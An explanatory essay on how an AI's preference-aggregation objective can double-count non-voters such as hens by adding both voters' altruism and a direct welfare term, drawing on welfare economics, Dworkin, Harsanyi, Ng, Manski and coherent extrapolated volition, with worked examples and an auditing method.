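# Double counting of non-voters: voters' altruism and separate welfare terms in an AI's value aggregation

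## Two ways of counting beings that have no vote

An AI system that acts for many people needs a rule for combining their preferences into one objective. The rule uses the preferences of certain people, but its results also affect beings nobody consulted, such as hens, fish, or children who will be born a century from now. A designer can protect these beings by relying on the people consulted to care about them, or by adding their welfare to the objective as a separate term. Doing both may count the same interest twice, and so give it more weight than anyone intended. Economists ran into this problem when they tried to include animals in their calculations of what a policy is worth, and the same problem arises for an AI that combines preferences.

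*Speciesism, altruism and the economics of animal welfare* (Lusk and Norwood, 2011) examines how economic calculations change once animals count as well as people. For example, an AI might have to decide whether to ban battery cages, the small wire enclosures in which many egg producers keep laying hens. The numbers here are invented. The ban makes eggs more expensive, and since people prefer cheap eggs, the AI's objective falls by 100 points. Many of the same people dislike the thought of hens in cages, and satisfying that preference adds 60 points. If the AI counts only these human preferences, the ban scores −40 overall. If it instead ignores people's feelings about hens and has a separate term for hen welfare, which also adds 60 points, the ban again scores −40. If it includes both, the ban scores +20, so the AI favors it.

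The arithmetic is correct, and each figure of 60 may be a fair measure of something. But both figures reflect the same hens leaving the same cages, and neither the people who surveyed the public nor those who measured hen welfare had any reason to ask whether the two should be added.

Here, a voter is a person whose preferences the aggregation takes as input, even if there is no election. A non-voter is a being whose welfare the decision affects but whose preferences are not an input. A social welfare function is a rule that turns the welfare or preferences of many beings into one ranking of outcomes. The AI's objective in the cage example is a simple sum. The altruism channel is the weight that hens receive because voters care about them. The direct term is the separate entry for the hens' own welfare, which does not depend on what voters think of hens.

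### Adding up preferences and adding up welfare

Much of the dispute about double counting turns on what exactly the AI is adding.

To add up preferences, the AI finds out how each voter would rank the possible outcomes and combines the rankings. A voter's ranking can reflect preferences about her own life, such as the price of her eggs (self-regarding preferences), and about the lives of others, such as her neighbour's health or the hens (other-regarding preferences). Hens affect the result only because voters care about them, so if every voter stopped caring, the hens would have no effect on it, however bad their cages were.

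To add up welfare, the AI assesses how well each being's own life is going, whether that being is a voter or a hen. A voter's opinion about hens counts only to the extent that thinking about them makes her own life better or worse.

The two sums can differ even for a single person. Suppose a voter supports the cage ban, moves abroad, and never learns that it passed. She got what she wanted, so a sum of preferences goes up on her account. If welfare is a matter of how a life feels from the inside, she adds nothing to a sum of welfare, because her life feels no different, though that sum still rises a good deal because of the hens.

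A sum that combines everything voters prefer with the hens' welfare can count the hens twice by accident, because the voters' preferences already take the hens into account. A sum of only preferences or only welfare avoids this problem.

A mixed sum is easy to build without noticing, partly because economists use the word "utility" both for how well a person's life goes and for what she wants. Lusk and Norwood write a person's utility as a quantity that rises with the goods she buys, with the private benefits she gets from better animal care, such as meat that she thinks tastes better, and with the utility of the animals themselves. Whether the animals' utility is part of how well her life goes, or only part of what she wants, depends on what one takes welfare to be. Dusel and Wieck (2025), in *Animal welfare in non-anthropocentric cost-benefit analysis and social welfare functions*, reviewed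 73 publications and found three accounts of welfare in them. Under preferentialism, welfare consists in getting what one prefers, so the voter who moved abroad is better off without knowing it. Under hedonism, welfare depends only on pleasure and suffering, so the ban helps her only if it makes her feel better. The third account ties welfare to a list of goods, such as health, that are good for a being whether it prefers them or not.

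Two careful people can therefore disagree about whether the same objective contains an error. One may read the voter's entry as a report of what she wants for the hens and conclude that it already includes the hens' interest. The other may read it as a record of her own satisfaction, so it doesn't include the hen's relief, which is a separate fact about another being. Dusel and Wieck found published defences of both positions.

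### Valuing animals directly and through people

In the lecture *Animal Economics*, Treich (2025) distinguishes a direct approach, which includes animals themselves in the social welfare function, from an indirect approach, which includes them through human preferences such as altruism. Dusel and Wieck illustrate the difference with a policy that reduces lameness among farmed pigs. An analyst can count the improvement in the pigs' welfare for its own sake, or count only the benefits to people, who may be glad for the pigs or may save on veterinary bills. The more closely human concern matches what the animals themselves would prefer, the more similar the two calculations become.

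The indirect approach has long been the norm. Johansson-Stenman (2018), in *Animal Welfare and Social Decisions*, calls the assumption behind it anthropocentric welfarism, the view that only human well-being counts in its own right. Carlier and Treich (2020), in *Directly Valuing Animal Welfare in (Environmental) Economics*, argue against it with a story about a superior species that takes over the Earth. The aliens apply sophisticated ideas of fairness to one another. They like to eat people but care somewhat about human welfare, so a few of the humans they raise for food are free-range and sell at a higher price. In the terms used here, the humans have an altruism channel but no direct term. Most readers will feel that something is missing, and more sympathy from the aliens does not seem to be the remedy. Carlier and Treich conclude that economists should value the welfare of sentient animals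 directly, at least sometimes.

The story supports including a direct term, but it leaves open how a designer should then treat the aliens' sympathy. Treich's lecture includes a function with both. Each person's utility is her material utility plus a share of every animal's utility, and the share depends on how much she cares about that animal. The function then adds every animal's utility again directly, multiplied by a moral weight for its species. Freeing a hen from a cage therefore raises the total once for the hen and once more for each person who cares about her. Dusel and Wieck report that no government yet uses functions of this sort to evaluate policies.

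### A design with only human inputs

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is the clearest example in AI of a purely indirect design. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as an answer to what a very powerful AI should be set to do if its builders could make it do anything. The AI would act on what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wish they were. Yudkowsky explains "extrapolated" with the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, when the diamond is actually in box B. Fred's decision is for A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for B.

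The AI would model every person's volition in this way and act where the volitions agree. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%.

Yudkowsky's proposal takes only humans as inputs. It starts from the billions of people alive today and leaves it to their extrapolated wishes whether to admit chimpanzees later. His later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, keeps that boundary. Young children and members of tribes that have never heard of AI are voters, while the dead and all non-human mammals are not. He gives several reasons for leaving mammals out. People might be wrong to think that mammals matter morally, and admitting them at the start would make the mistake permanent. Animals' extrapolated wishes might also be ones that any human would regret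 having included. Finally, in fairness to other people, someone who wants animals protected should have to use some of her own voting strength on it, because her neighbour may not share the wish.

On this view, animals should still do well. Few people would gain much from hurting them in a world with a superintelligence, so even a small group that strongly objects ought to prevail. Others have proposed making animals inputs in their own right, which would turn them from non-voters into voters. But CEV as Yudkowsky designed it counts animals only through people's altruism, so it doesn't count them twice. Double counting arises only if someone adds a separate term for animals' welfare.

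### How a design comes to have both

A designer might well add a separate welfare term, because the argument above depends heavily on voters being kind. Yudkowsky worried that only 20% of people might turn out to care about niceness once the AI has extrapolated their wishes. The rest might pass a rule that lets anyone with computing power create innocent sentient beings and torture them, since they would lose nothing by it. He called this a real possibility but still advised against adjusting the design to exclude it, because builders who tamper with CEV to get the right answer may as well give it up. In Arbital's version, 90% don't care, and the proposed remedy is to give the people who contributed to the project a yes-or-no vote on the result. If they reject it, the AI runs the process again without the volitions that would disregard others if they had the power. This changes who votes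 but does not put the victims' welfare into the objective, so a designer who wants a firmer guarantee will be tempted to add it.

Evidence about people's concern for animals supports the same conclusion. Lusk and Norwood ran an experiment with American consumers and found that they placed a large average value on farm animal welfare for altruistic reasons, but that a small subset of the participants accounted for it. Treich cites research in which people would pay about as much to save 2,000 birds from an oil spill as to save 200,000. A direct term that adds up each bird's welfare avoids this insensitivity to numbers, which is a good reason to want one. But adding it does not remove the voters' uneven concern from the rest of the sum.

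An objective can also end up with both channels without anyone deciding to include both. Suppose one team at a company builds an objective from what users say they prefer, and another, whose job is to prevent harm to animals, adds a penalty for animal suffering. Each team tests its own part and finds it reasonable. Both channels already appear in government analysis. Dusel and Wieck describe how analysts of farm policy regularly include people's willingness to pay for animal welfare. When the main purpose of a policy is to help animals, analysts in the EU and the UK also record its effects on the animals themselves, but in words or non-monetary units, so for now nobody adds the two together. That may change, because ANR, the French research funding agency, lists a project coordinated by Treich that plans to "compare or combine" cost-benefit analyses centred on humans with ones that cover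 all sentient beings. Anyone who combines the two, rather than just comparing them, will have to decide what to do about the overlap.

Double counting is hardest to notice when it comes from the data. A designer may believe that her preference data reflect only people's interests as consumers, and so add a direct term for the hens' welfare to the objective. Dusel and Wieck point out that standard surveys of willingness to pay for animal welfare mix the benefits people expect from the product, such as better-tasting meat, with their altruism towards animals and even towards other people. If her data come from such surveys, they already include some concern for the hens, and the direct term counts the hens a second time.

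Voters' opinions can also enter the direct term. Some studies in the review weight an animal's welfare by the public's ethical convictions, as measured by surveys. Johansson-Stenman asked a representative sample of Swedes how animal suffering should count in public decisions. According to Dusel and Wieck's review, 49.3% of the 1,072 respondents said it should count equally with human suffering, 43.5% said it should count for less, and only 3.2% wanted it to count solely through human altruism. That is strong support for a direct term, though Dusel and Wieck caution that the questions are abstract and that respondents may not all understand such weights the same way. An AI that sets its direct term by a survey like this one, and also adds up the same people's preferences about farming, draws on their concern for animals in both places.

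A designer who suspects an overlap should first measure how much the objective changes when a hen's welfare rises by one unit and nothing else changes. That quantity is the hen's total weight, which combines the direct term and the altruism channel. One of the two may dominate, or the total may be smaller than expected. The designer should ask whether the weight is too high only after measuring it. That question is moral as well as technical, since the 120 points in the cage example might be exactly what the hens are owed. If the weight is too high, the designer has to discount either the voters' concern or the hens' own entry. Discounting the voters' concern overrides part of what they asked for, while discounting the hens' entry leaves the hens more dependent on the voters' goodwill.

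## Working out the total weight each being receives

Take an AI that decides for several voters, and whose decisions also affect a herd of animals. Voter i has a welfare level sᵢ, the herd has a welfare level h, and the number aᵢ is how much voter i cares about the herd compared with herself. If aᵢ is 0.5, she would give up half a unit of her own welfare for the herd to gain one unit. Her utility, in the sense of what she wants overall, is

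Uᵢ = sᵢ + aᵢh

The AI's objective is the sum of the voters' utilities plus a direct term, dh. Collecting everything that multiplies h gives

objective = Σsᵢ + (d + Σaᵢ)h

The herd's total weight is d + Σaᵢ, where d comes from its separate welfare term and Σaᵢ comes from the voters' altruism. Each voter's welfare has a weight of 1, as long as voters don't care about one another.

Suppose there are ten voters, each with a = 0.5, and the designer sets d = 1 because she wants the herd to count as much as a person. The voters' altruism adds another 10 × 0.5 = 5, so the herd's total weight is 6. The AI would then take one unit of welfare from each of five voters to give the herd one unit. Some would deny that the extra 5 is a mistake, since each voter's preference enters the sum only once, but the designer should at least know that the herd's weight is six times what she intended.

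Lusk and Norwood published nearly the same formula. They measure an animal's benefit by its willingness to pay, for example the value of the feed a pig would give up for a larger pen, and give that benefit a weight of λ + γ. λ is people's altruism, and γ converts an animal's dollar into the number of human dollars that matter as much, because $100 may matter little to a person but make the difference between misery and bliss for a hog. A correct γ already puts animals and humans on one scale, so adding λ makes a unit of animal well-being count 1 + λ/γ times as much as the same unit of human well-being, although Lusk and Norwood present the function as treating farm animals and humans equally. In *Animal Welfare Economics*, Lusk and Norwood (2011) give a hypothetical case in which Californians as a group gain $0.25 for every dollar by which hens are better off, so a cage ban worth $100 million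 to the hens enters the calculation as $125 million.

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* gives a reason for adding utilities by applying a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi to Yudkowsky's proposal. If people and the AI all have consistent preferences over gambles, and the AI prefers whatever everyone prefers, its objective has to be a weighted sum of people's utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and it covers only the voters' part of the objective, so a designer who adds dh needs some other reason for it.

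All the figures here make the large assumption that the herd counts as one being and that every being has the same welfare range, the distance between the worst and the best its life can go. Suppose the AI scores every being's welfare from 0 to 1, but the herd's true range is a tenth of a person's. One point on the herd's scale is then a tenth of a real unit of welfare, so a weight of 6 per point is a weight of 60 per real unit. The research group Rethink Priorities (2020) began a series comparing capacity for welfare across species, partly because the answers might move many resources towards invertebrates and non-mammal vertebrates.

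### More voters, more weight

Now suppose the AI has a million voters, each with a = 0.001. Each voter hardly cares about the herd and would give up only a thousandth of a unit for it to gain a whole one. Yet the altruism channel alone gives the herd a weight of 1,000, and a direct term of 1 raises that only to 1,001. If the AI gains another million voters like these, the herd's weight nearly doubles, although nothing about the herd has changed.

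The herd has gained weight relative to each individual voter, but not relative to the voters as a whole, because their combined weight doubles too. The effect therefore shows up when a few people bear the cost. Suppose a measure gives the herd one unit, which counts as a benefit of 1,001. If it costs each of the first million voters 0.002, the total cost is 2,000 and the AI rejects it. If it instead costs 500 farmers a full unit each, the total cost is 500 and the AI goes ahead. With the direct term alone, the AI would have rejected the second measure as well.

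Lusk and Norwood's auction shows how large the effect can be with real money. The 126 participants in the hen sessions bid to have hens raised in an aviary with outdoor access instead of in cages. They knew they would never eat the eggs, so taste and food safety gave them no reason to bid. The average bid was $57.18 for 1,000 hens. Multiplying that by the roughly 222 million adults in the United States gives $12.7 billion for those 1,000 hens, while the country's entire egg production, from 284 million hens, was worth $7 billion. At the same average bid, the total for the same hens would be a tenth as large in a country with a tenth as many adults.

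The median bid was $2, and 29% of participants bid nothing. Without the 8% who bid more than the average, the mean falls to $4.92. But $4.92 from every adult still comes to more than $1 billion for 1,000 hens, so the total is large mostly because of the number of people, not the high bids.

The same thing happens when people care about other people. Eden and Piacquadio, in *The Ethical Mirror*, show that a social ranking which obeys the Pareto principle (if everyone prefers one outcome to another, it must rank higher) has to follow people's ethical views closely. Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, takes this to mean that such a ranking largely ignores people's self-regarding preferences. The formula helps explain this, because a person's stake in her own life enters the sum once, while opinions about how she should fare can enter once for every voter.

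The altruism channel also favours popular beings. Suppose the million voters care about elephants at an average of 0.001, three of them care about a species of farmed shrimp at 0.5 each, and nobody has heard of a deep-sea worm. The altruism channel gives the elephants 1,000, the shrimp 1.5 and the worm 0. Adding a direct term of 1 for each brings the totals to 1,001, 2.5 and 1. If the designer later drops the direct term, the elephants lose about 0.1% of their weight, the shrimp 40% and the worm all of it. The direct term therefore matters most for beings few people care about, which are also the beings it double-counts least.

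A large enough direct weight can outweigh voters' concern. Eden (2024), in *The Irrelevance of Intergenerational Altruism for Social Discounting*, models people who care about their descendants and finds that this altruism has only negligible effects on the ranking once the social welfare function gives enough weight to future generations' utilities. For the elephants, d would have to be about 100,000 before voters' concern fell to 1% of the total.

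### Giving every voter the same influence

In the formula, an egoist contributes a weight of 1 to the objective, all of it on herself, while a voter with a = 1 contributes 2. A designer may think this unfair to the egoist and normalise the votes, rescaling each voter's utility so that everyone has the same total influence. The best-known version is relative utilitarianism, which rescales each person's utility to run from 0 to 1 before adding. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derived it from weakened versions of the economist Kenneth Arrow's axioms for social choice.

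Suppose nine voters are egoists and the tenth has a = 1. With equal welfare ranges, her utility s + h can run from 0 to 2, so the AI halves it. Her vote then gives a weight of 0.5 to her own welfare and 0.5 to the herd's, while each egoist's vote still gives a weight of 1 to his own. Her concern for the herd therefore reduces the weight on her own welfare, much as Yudkowsky wanted.

But she also pays when the herd isn't involved. If she and an egoist both need the last appointment at a clinic, and both would gain equally from it, the AI gives it to the egoist, because a unit of his welfare counts twice as much as a unit of hers. Mori makes the general point that normalising a person's utility lets her concern for others affect how society compares any two people. (Mori's own theorems confine such concern to setting the weights on people's self-regarding utilities.)

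How much weight the altruist loses on her own welfare depends on how the method scales her preferences. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes each stakeholder's preferences as a list of weights and scales every list to the same Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. This gives the altruist about 0.71 for herself and 0.71 for the herd. The paper also mentions scaling the weights to add up to 1, which gives the earlier 0.5 and 0.5. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that aggregation rules, including equal weighting, encode different normative priorities. The scaling of votes deserves the same scrutiny, because it determines how much a kind person's own life counts.

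The heart-transplant method then averages the lists instead of adding them. Averaging alone keeps the ratios between weights the same, since it divides every weight by the same number, but a designer who adds a direct term afterwards can give it more weight than intended. With ten voters and a = 0.5, averaging without normalising gives each voter's own welfare a weight of 0.1 and the herd's a weight of 0.5. Adding d = 1 after averaging raises the herd's weight to 1.5, which is 15 times a voter's weight, whereas adding it before averaging would make the herd's weight 6 times a voter's.

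Normalising does not remove the overlap when most voters share the concern. If the weights that each of the same ten voters assigns must add up to 1, each gives two thirds to herself and one third to the herd. The herd's weight from altruism falls from 5 to 3.3, but each voter's weight on herself falls in the same proportion, so the herd still gets five times that weight from altruism alone. The direct term stays at 1, which is now one and a half times a voter's weight on herself. The herd's total therefore rises from 6 to 6.5 times a voter's weight on herself.

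The assumption of equal welfare ranges matters a good deal here. If the herd is a hundred animals, each with as wide a range as a person, and the altruist values a unit of welfare equally whoever receives it, her utility can run from 0 to 101. After normalisation, less than 1% of her vote goes to her own welfare.

### Voters who care about one another

So far the voters have cared only about themselves and the herd. Suppose instead that there are two voters, and that each puts 0.2 on the other's total utility and 0.1 on the herd:

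U₁ = s₁ + 0.2U₂ + 0.1h

U₂ = s₂ + 0.2U₁ + 0.1h

When the first voter's life improves, the second is pleased, which pleases the first a little more, and so on in ever smaller steps. Adding the two equations and solving for the sum gives

U₁ + U₂ = 1.25(s₁ + s₂) + 0.25h

Each voter's welfare gets a total weight of 1.25, and the herd's gets 0.25. Without the voters' concern for each other, the weights would be 1 and 0.2. That concern raises every weight by a quarter, so it gives the herd no advantage: the ratio of the herd's weight to a voter's is 0.2 either way.

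Voters' concern for each other weakens a direct term relative to the other terms, which grow while it stays the same size. With d = 1, the herd in this example has a total weight of 1.25, the same as a voter. If the voters were indifferent to each other, the herd would have 1.2 and a voter would have 1.

The constant ratio also depends on what each voter cares about in the other. Here each cares about everything the other wants, including what the other wants for the herd. If each cared only about how the other's own life goes, each voter would receive a total weight of 1.2 and the herd 0.2, a ratio of one sixth. A designer who asks people how much they care about their neighbours needs to know which kind of care they mean.

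Strong mutual concern can make the equations useless. *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (Bergstrom, 1999) examines when utilities that depend on one another determine a unique utility function for each person. In a model like this one, they do if the weights each voter puts on all other voters' utilities add up to less than 1. This condition is harder to meet when there are more voters. If each of a million voters puts a weight of 0.001 on every other voter's utility, each voter's weights add up to about 1,000. The solution then assigns negative weights, so the AI's objective falls whenever someone's life improves.

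### Auditing a system whose formula is hidden

When an AI has learned its objective from examples, there may be no d or aᵢ to look up. An auditor can still measure the total weight if she can give the system test cases and see the scores it assigns.

A tester can measure the hens' total weight by writing two cases that differ only in the hens' welfare, by one unit, and recording how much the score changes. Both cases should state that the voters' own outcomes stay the same. If the system is told only that the hens have left their cages, it may infer that eggs now cost more, and the loss to shoppers would make the hens' weight look smaller than it is. The voters' preferences about the hens must stay in the input, or the test will measure only the direct welfare term.

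To interpret the change in score, she needs to compare it with another change. As Mori notes, weights on different people's utilities can't be compared directly unless those utilities share a scale. So she writes a second pair of cases, in which the herd stays the same and one voter's own welfare rises by one unit, and divides the first change by the second. In the illustration with ten voters, the score rises by 6 for the herd and by 1 for the voter. If the system multiplies all its scores by 40, the changes are 240 and 40, and the ratio is still 6. She should repeat the second test with several voters, some of them altruists, because a system that normalises votes will give different results for different people.

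If the designer intended a weight of 1, the audit has found an excess of 5. To find its source, the auditor can replace the voters' preferences with ones that leave out the herd and run the test again. In a system that simply adds, the result drops to 1, which is the direct term. She can also restore the original preferences and add ten more voters like the first ten. The result then rises to 11, so the designer can expect the excess to grow as the system gains users.

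If a system chooses between options without revealing a score, the auditor can use gambles, as Mori does to define how one person's gain trades off against another's. The auditor offers the system a choice between a certain gain of one unit for a voter and a chance of one unit for the herd, then lowers the chance until the system switches to the voter. If it switches at one in six, the herd's weight is 6, assuming the system maximises its expected score.

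The insensitivity to numbers seen with the oil-spill birds also appeared in the auction. The average bid was $0.98 for one hen and $57.18 for 1,000, only 58 times as much. An auditor who measured the voters' concern for a single hen and multiplied by 1,000 would overstate their concern for 1,000 hens by a factor of about 17. She should therefore test with changes as large as those the system will decide on.

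## Deciding whether counting both is a mistake

An audit can show that a herd has six times the weight its designer intended, but not whether the extra weight is an error. That depends on whether one person's concern for another being should count when the AI already counts that being's interests. The best-known argument against counting it uses the example of a swimming pool where everyone has a vote.

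### Dworkin's swimmers and Hart's reply

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the argument in a February 1976 essay in The New York Review of Books about two rejected applicants to law school. The University of Texas had rejected Sweatt in 1945 because he was black, and the University of Washington had rejected DeFunis in 1970 under a policy that favoured minority applicants. Dworkin wanted to condemn Texas and defend Washington, but Texas could also defend its decision. Preferences there probably favoured segregation on balance, even allowing for how strongly some people opposed it, so a policy of satisfying as many preferences as possible might have kept Sweatt out.

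Dworkin answered by separating personal preferences, for enjoying some good or opportunity oneself, from external preferences, about what goods and opportunities other people get. These correspond roughly to self-regarding and other-regarding preferences. A white applicant may want segregation because it improves his own chances (a personal preference), because he despises black people (an external preference), or for both reasons.

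Dworkin argued that adding up preferences looks fair because a person's chance of getting something depends on how much he wants it and how many others want it too, not on what others think of him. Counting external preferences, which are preferences about what other people get, makes his chance depend on others' opinion of him as well. If healthy racists want scarce medicine to go to a white patient instead of a black patient who needs it more, and officials count that preference, the black patient suffers because of other people's low opinion of him.

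Kind preferences have a similar effect. Suppose a town can afford either a pool or a theatre, and many people who never swim prefer the pool because they admire athletes. Each swimmer benefits from his own preference and from that of a non-swimmer who enjoys his swimming. Dworkin called this "a form of double counting".

H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, replied in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979) that each person's preference still counts once, including the non-swimmer's. Chang reports in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000) that Hart thought leaving out the non-swimmer's preference would be "undercounting", which denies the non-swimmer equal respect.

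Suppose 40 people want to swim, 50 want to go to the theatre, and 20 who would use neither prefer the pool for the swimmers' sake. The pool wins by 60 to 50. Hart can point out that 110 people voted and the town counted 110 preferences. Dworkin can point out that 40 people who wanted the pool for themselves beat 50 who wanted the theatre for themselves, because each swimmer's interest carried one and a half times the weight of a theatre-goer's. They agree on the arithmetic, but Hart counts preferences by who holds them and Dworkin by whose life they are about. A being's total weight is a count of Dworkin's kind, so a designer can't settle the dispute just by showing that the total is larger than the direct term.

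Chang objects that counting external preferences looks like double counting only to someone who has already decided, on other grounds, that they shouldn't count. Dworkin later said that he meant "double counting" as a summary of his argument, not as the argument itself. His argument is that nobody's share should depend on other people's esteem. This is persuasive in the case of Sweatt, whom other people's contempt would have kept out of law school. It is harder to see how the theatre-goers were wronged if 20 of their neighbours were simply fond of the swimmers.

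### Hens have no vote of their own

The swimmers' own votes already count their interests, so other voters' altruism toward them counts those interests again. Altruism alone doesn't count the hens twice, because they have no votes. The overlap begins when the designer adds a direct term for the hens' welfare.

Dworkin's remedy therefore works differently for hens. Swimmers still have their own votes if the town ignores external preferences, but if an AI ignores them and has no direct term for hens, the hens' welfare gets no weight at all. Dworkin also noted that people who suffer from others' external preferences may be unable to form preferences of their own that would restore the balance, and hens can never form such preferences.

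One of Dworkin's readers objected that any welfare programme depends on external preferences. He replied that July in The New York Review of Books that an official can defend such a programme with an "ideal argument", which appeals directly to a principle such as fairness rather than to how many people accept it. On that argument, popular support helps the programme pass, but the programme is just as justified where most people oppose it.

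A direct term can also rest on an ideal argument, if the designer includes it because hens' suffering matters in itself. By Dworkin's reasoning, neither the voters' agreement with her nor their indifference would then be a reason to change the weight she gives the hens.

### Which preferences to filter out

The political philosopher Robert Goodin gave the name "laundering preferences" to excluding certain kinds of preference before adding up the rest. One worry is that a designer who claims to respect what people want will discard whatever she dislikes. Goodin's answer, as Chang presents it, is that the reasons for adding up preferences can also be reasons to exclude some of them. If the designer adds them up because everyone deserves equal consideration, she already has a reason to exclude a preference that some people should get less consideration than others.

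John Harsanyi, whose theorem gives a reason for adding utilities, changed his mind about how much to filter people's preferences. According to Chang, he at first excluded only antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy and malice, and kept people's altruism towards family and friends. He argued that our duties to others rest on general goodwill, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige us to help him hurt another. He thought a spiteful person still belongs to the moral community even though his spiteful preferences should be excluded.

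By 1988 Harsanyi had come to agree with Dworkin that the nature of utilitarian ethics suggests excluding all external preferences, including kind ones. One reason to exclude many of the kind ones, according to Chang, is that people sympathise most readily with those who resemble them, so their sympathy brings partiality into a sum that should be impartial. The same partiality may explain why a population cares more about elephants than shrimp.

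Dworkin later gave another reason, which concerns moral and political beliefs. A utilitarian holds that everyone's preferences deserve equal weight, so he must regard a Nazi's theory as false and can't treat the Nazi's political preferences as neutrally as a taste for music. Chang replies that a utilitarian can consistently think a theory false and still count the preferences of people who believe it. He adds that Dworkin's reasoning would exclude preferences based on any moral theory that competes with utilitarianism, including attractive ones. For example, a voter who wants cages banned because she thinks animals have rights would not have that preference counted.

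Harsanyi saw that if racists outnumber their victims by enough, a sum that counts their hatred will favour killing the victims. Chang points out that giving hatred less weight only raises the number of racists this would take, so he excludes hatred completely. Likewise, if an AI halves the weight of every voter's concern for hens, doubling the number of voters restores the original total. But the danger there is that a few farmers lose a lot for the hens' sake, which is serious, but far less so than murder. So the argument for excluding hatred completely doesn't show that a designer must exclude altruism too.

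Filters can also exclude too many preferences. Dworkin wanted to exclude even some preferences about a person's own life, such as an ascetic's wish to consume less so that others can have more. Chang objects that a planner following this rule would ignore the satisfaction environmentalists get from recycling, and would see a benefit in getting them to recycle less. He would count any preference about one's own life, whatever moral view inspired it. His rule would count a shopper's preference not to eat eggs from caged hens, but not her wish that her neighbours' eggs come from uncaged hens.

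### Feeling better and caring anyway

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng agrees that some altruism leads to double counting, but thinks Dworkin and Harsanyi exclude too much. In *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, Ng (1999) distinguishes two ways of caring about someone else. If a person is happier because the other is doing well, her own life has improved, which Ng calls "minding". If she would help even when it made her less happy overall, the part of her preference that her happiness doesn't explain is "concerning". Most parents have both. They are happy when their children are, and many would also help their children even if it left them less happy overall.

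Some economists had told Ng that pure concern doesn't exist, because anyone who chooses to help must be happier for it. He replied with a thought experiment in which a devil gives you two seconds to press one of two buttons. Button A sends you to a paradise worth 1,000 trillion units of happiness and everyone else to hell. Button B sends you to a paradise worth 999 trillion and everyone else to a pleasant place. Either way, you forget this world completely, so you won't feel guilty. Ng expects most people to press B, even though A would make them happier.

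To show why an AI or a government should leave pure concern out, he imagines a society of an egoist and an altruist. The egoist's utility is simply his own welfare. The altruist's is her own welfare plus half of his. They must choose between two outcomes, x and y:

| Outcome | Egoist's welfare | Altruist's welfare | Sum of welfare | Sum of utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| y | 6 | 2 | 8 | 11 |

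Adding utilities favours y, because the egoist's welfare counts 1.5 times and the altruist's only once. But in both outcomes one person has a welfare of 2, and the other has 7 in x and only 6 in y. Any rule that treats the two people alike and ranks more welfare above less must therefore rank x above y. The altruist's concern for the egoist makes the sum higher in y, even though she prefers x with that concern included, since her utility is 8 in x and 5 in y.

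Someone might answer that the egoist deserves the extra weight because she cares about him and he doesn't care about her. Ng compares this with the law on neglectful parents, which intervenes so that a child's welfare counts as much as the parents' and would overcorrect if it made the child's count for more. Like hens, the child has no say in the decision. A direct term modelled on this law would add only the weight that voters' concern leaves out. In the earlier illustration, ten voters' concern already gives a herd a weight of 5 and the designer wants it to have 1, so such a term would add nothing.

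Ng excludes pure concern for others only where the sum already counts their welfare in full, and he allows "others" to include animals. So his argument gives an AI no reason to remove voters' concern for hens if the AI has no direct term for the hens' welfare. If it has a direct term that counts the hens at half their proper weight, the argument still doesn't justify removing all of that concern.

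Ng includes an altruist's feelings about other people's welfare in the sum because those feelings are part of the altruist's own welfare. Suppose two otherwise similar people draw lots to decide which of them will die. One has no close friends, and the other has many relatives who would suffer greatly from her death. Most people would hope that the second survives, and Ng thinks they are right, because grief is suffering too. By the same reasoning, he would partly reject Dworkin's example. If a non-swimmer really takes pleasure in other people's swimming, that pleasure is his own, and counting it doesn't count the swimmers again.

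The difference can be large. Suppose each of the ten voters has a concern of 0.5 for the herd, made up of 0.1 of minding and 0.4 of pure concern. If the herd's direct term is 1, leaving out pure concern reduces its total weight from 6 to 2, and 1 of the remaining 2 comes from the voters' own happiness.

But happiness depends on popularity too. In Ng's lottery, the friendless person's life counts for less because nobody would mourn her, so Dworkin's complaint about esteem also applies here. Ng accepts that, in practice, society may have to ignore many external preferences because of measurement difficulties and bad side effects, even when those preferences affect people's happiness.

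### Why economists might count concern

Ng wants society to add up happiness, while the economist Charles Manski starts from what people want. In *What is the general Welfare?* (2025), Manski argues that economists often assume people care only about their own circumstances, but the concept of utility doesn't require this. A person can want society to be fair and have her own view about whose interests matter, including those of future generations and "other forms of life". If a social welfare function is supposed to express a population's values, Manski thinks it should include preferences like these.

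He cites Fehr and Charness, who reviewed experiments on how people treat one another. They argue that it makes little sense to work out the best policy for egoists when real people aren't egoists, especially in a discipline that claims to respect people's preferences.

Manski's model also shows how easily an economist could miss such preferences. Under certain assumptions, including that no single person's choice noticeably affects society, a rational person acts exactly as an egoist would, however much she cares about equality. If she set policy, she might still give up some of her own prosperity to make society more equal. For example, a voter may buy the cheapest eggs because her one carton makes no difference to the hens, and still want the AI to ban cages. An AI that learned only from her shopping would conclude that she didn't care about the hens.

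Manski quotes the economist Marc Fleurbaey's explanation that economists usually ignore altruism and jealousy so that what people receive doesn't depend on how kindness and ill will happen to be distributed. Manski treats this as a way to simplify the analysis, but it is also Dworkin's point about fairness, and showing that people really have these feelings doesn't answer it. Manski acknowledges that some people want more inequality or favour discrimination, and his general framework can include their preferences too. A designer who wants to count altruism but not malice still needs a filter like Harsanyi's early one.

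His argument also supports using the altruism channel alone more than it supports using both. In the social welfare functions he studies, only the utilities of the population's members count. If voters disagree about whether hens matter, the function has to combine their differing views, whereas a designer who adds a direct term for hens decides the question herself.

### What a vote represents

Ng and Manski can both be right if they mean different things by adding up people's utilities. The designer of an AI has to decide what its votes represent before she can say whether they should include a voter's concern for hens.

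A vote may measure how well the voter's own life is going, which *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* describes as an assumption behind social welfare functions. If so, the vote should include any happiness the voter gets from the hens' relief, but not pure concern for them. The hens then need a direct term at full size, because the votes don't include their welfare. A designer who thinks that getting what one wants is itself a form of welfare will put the concern back into the vote, but would then have to defend choosing y in Ng's example.

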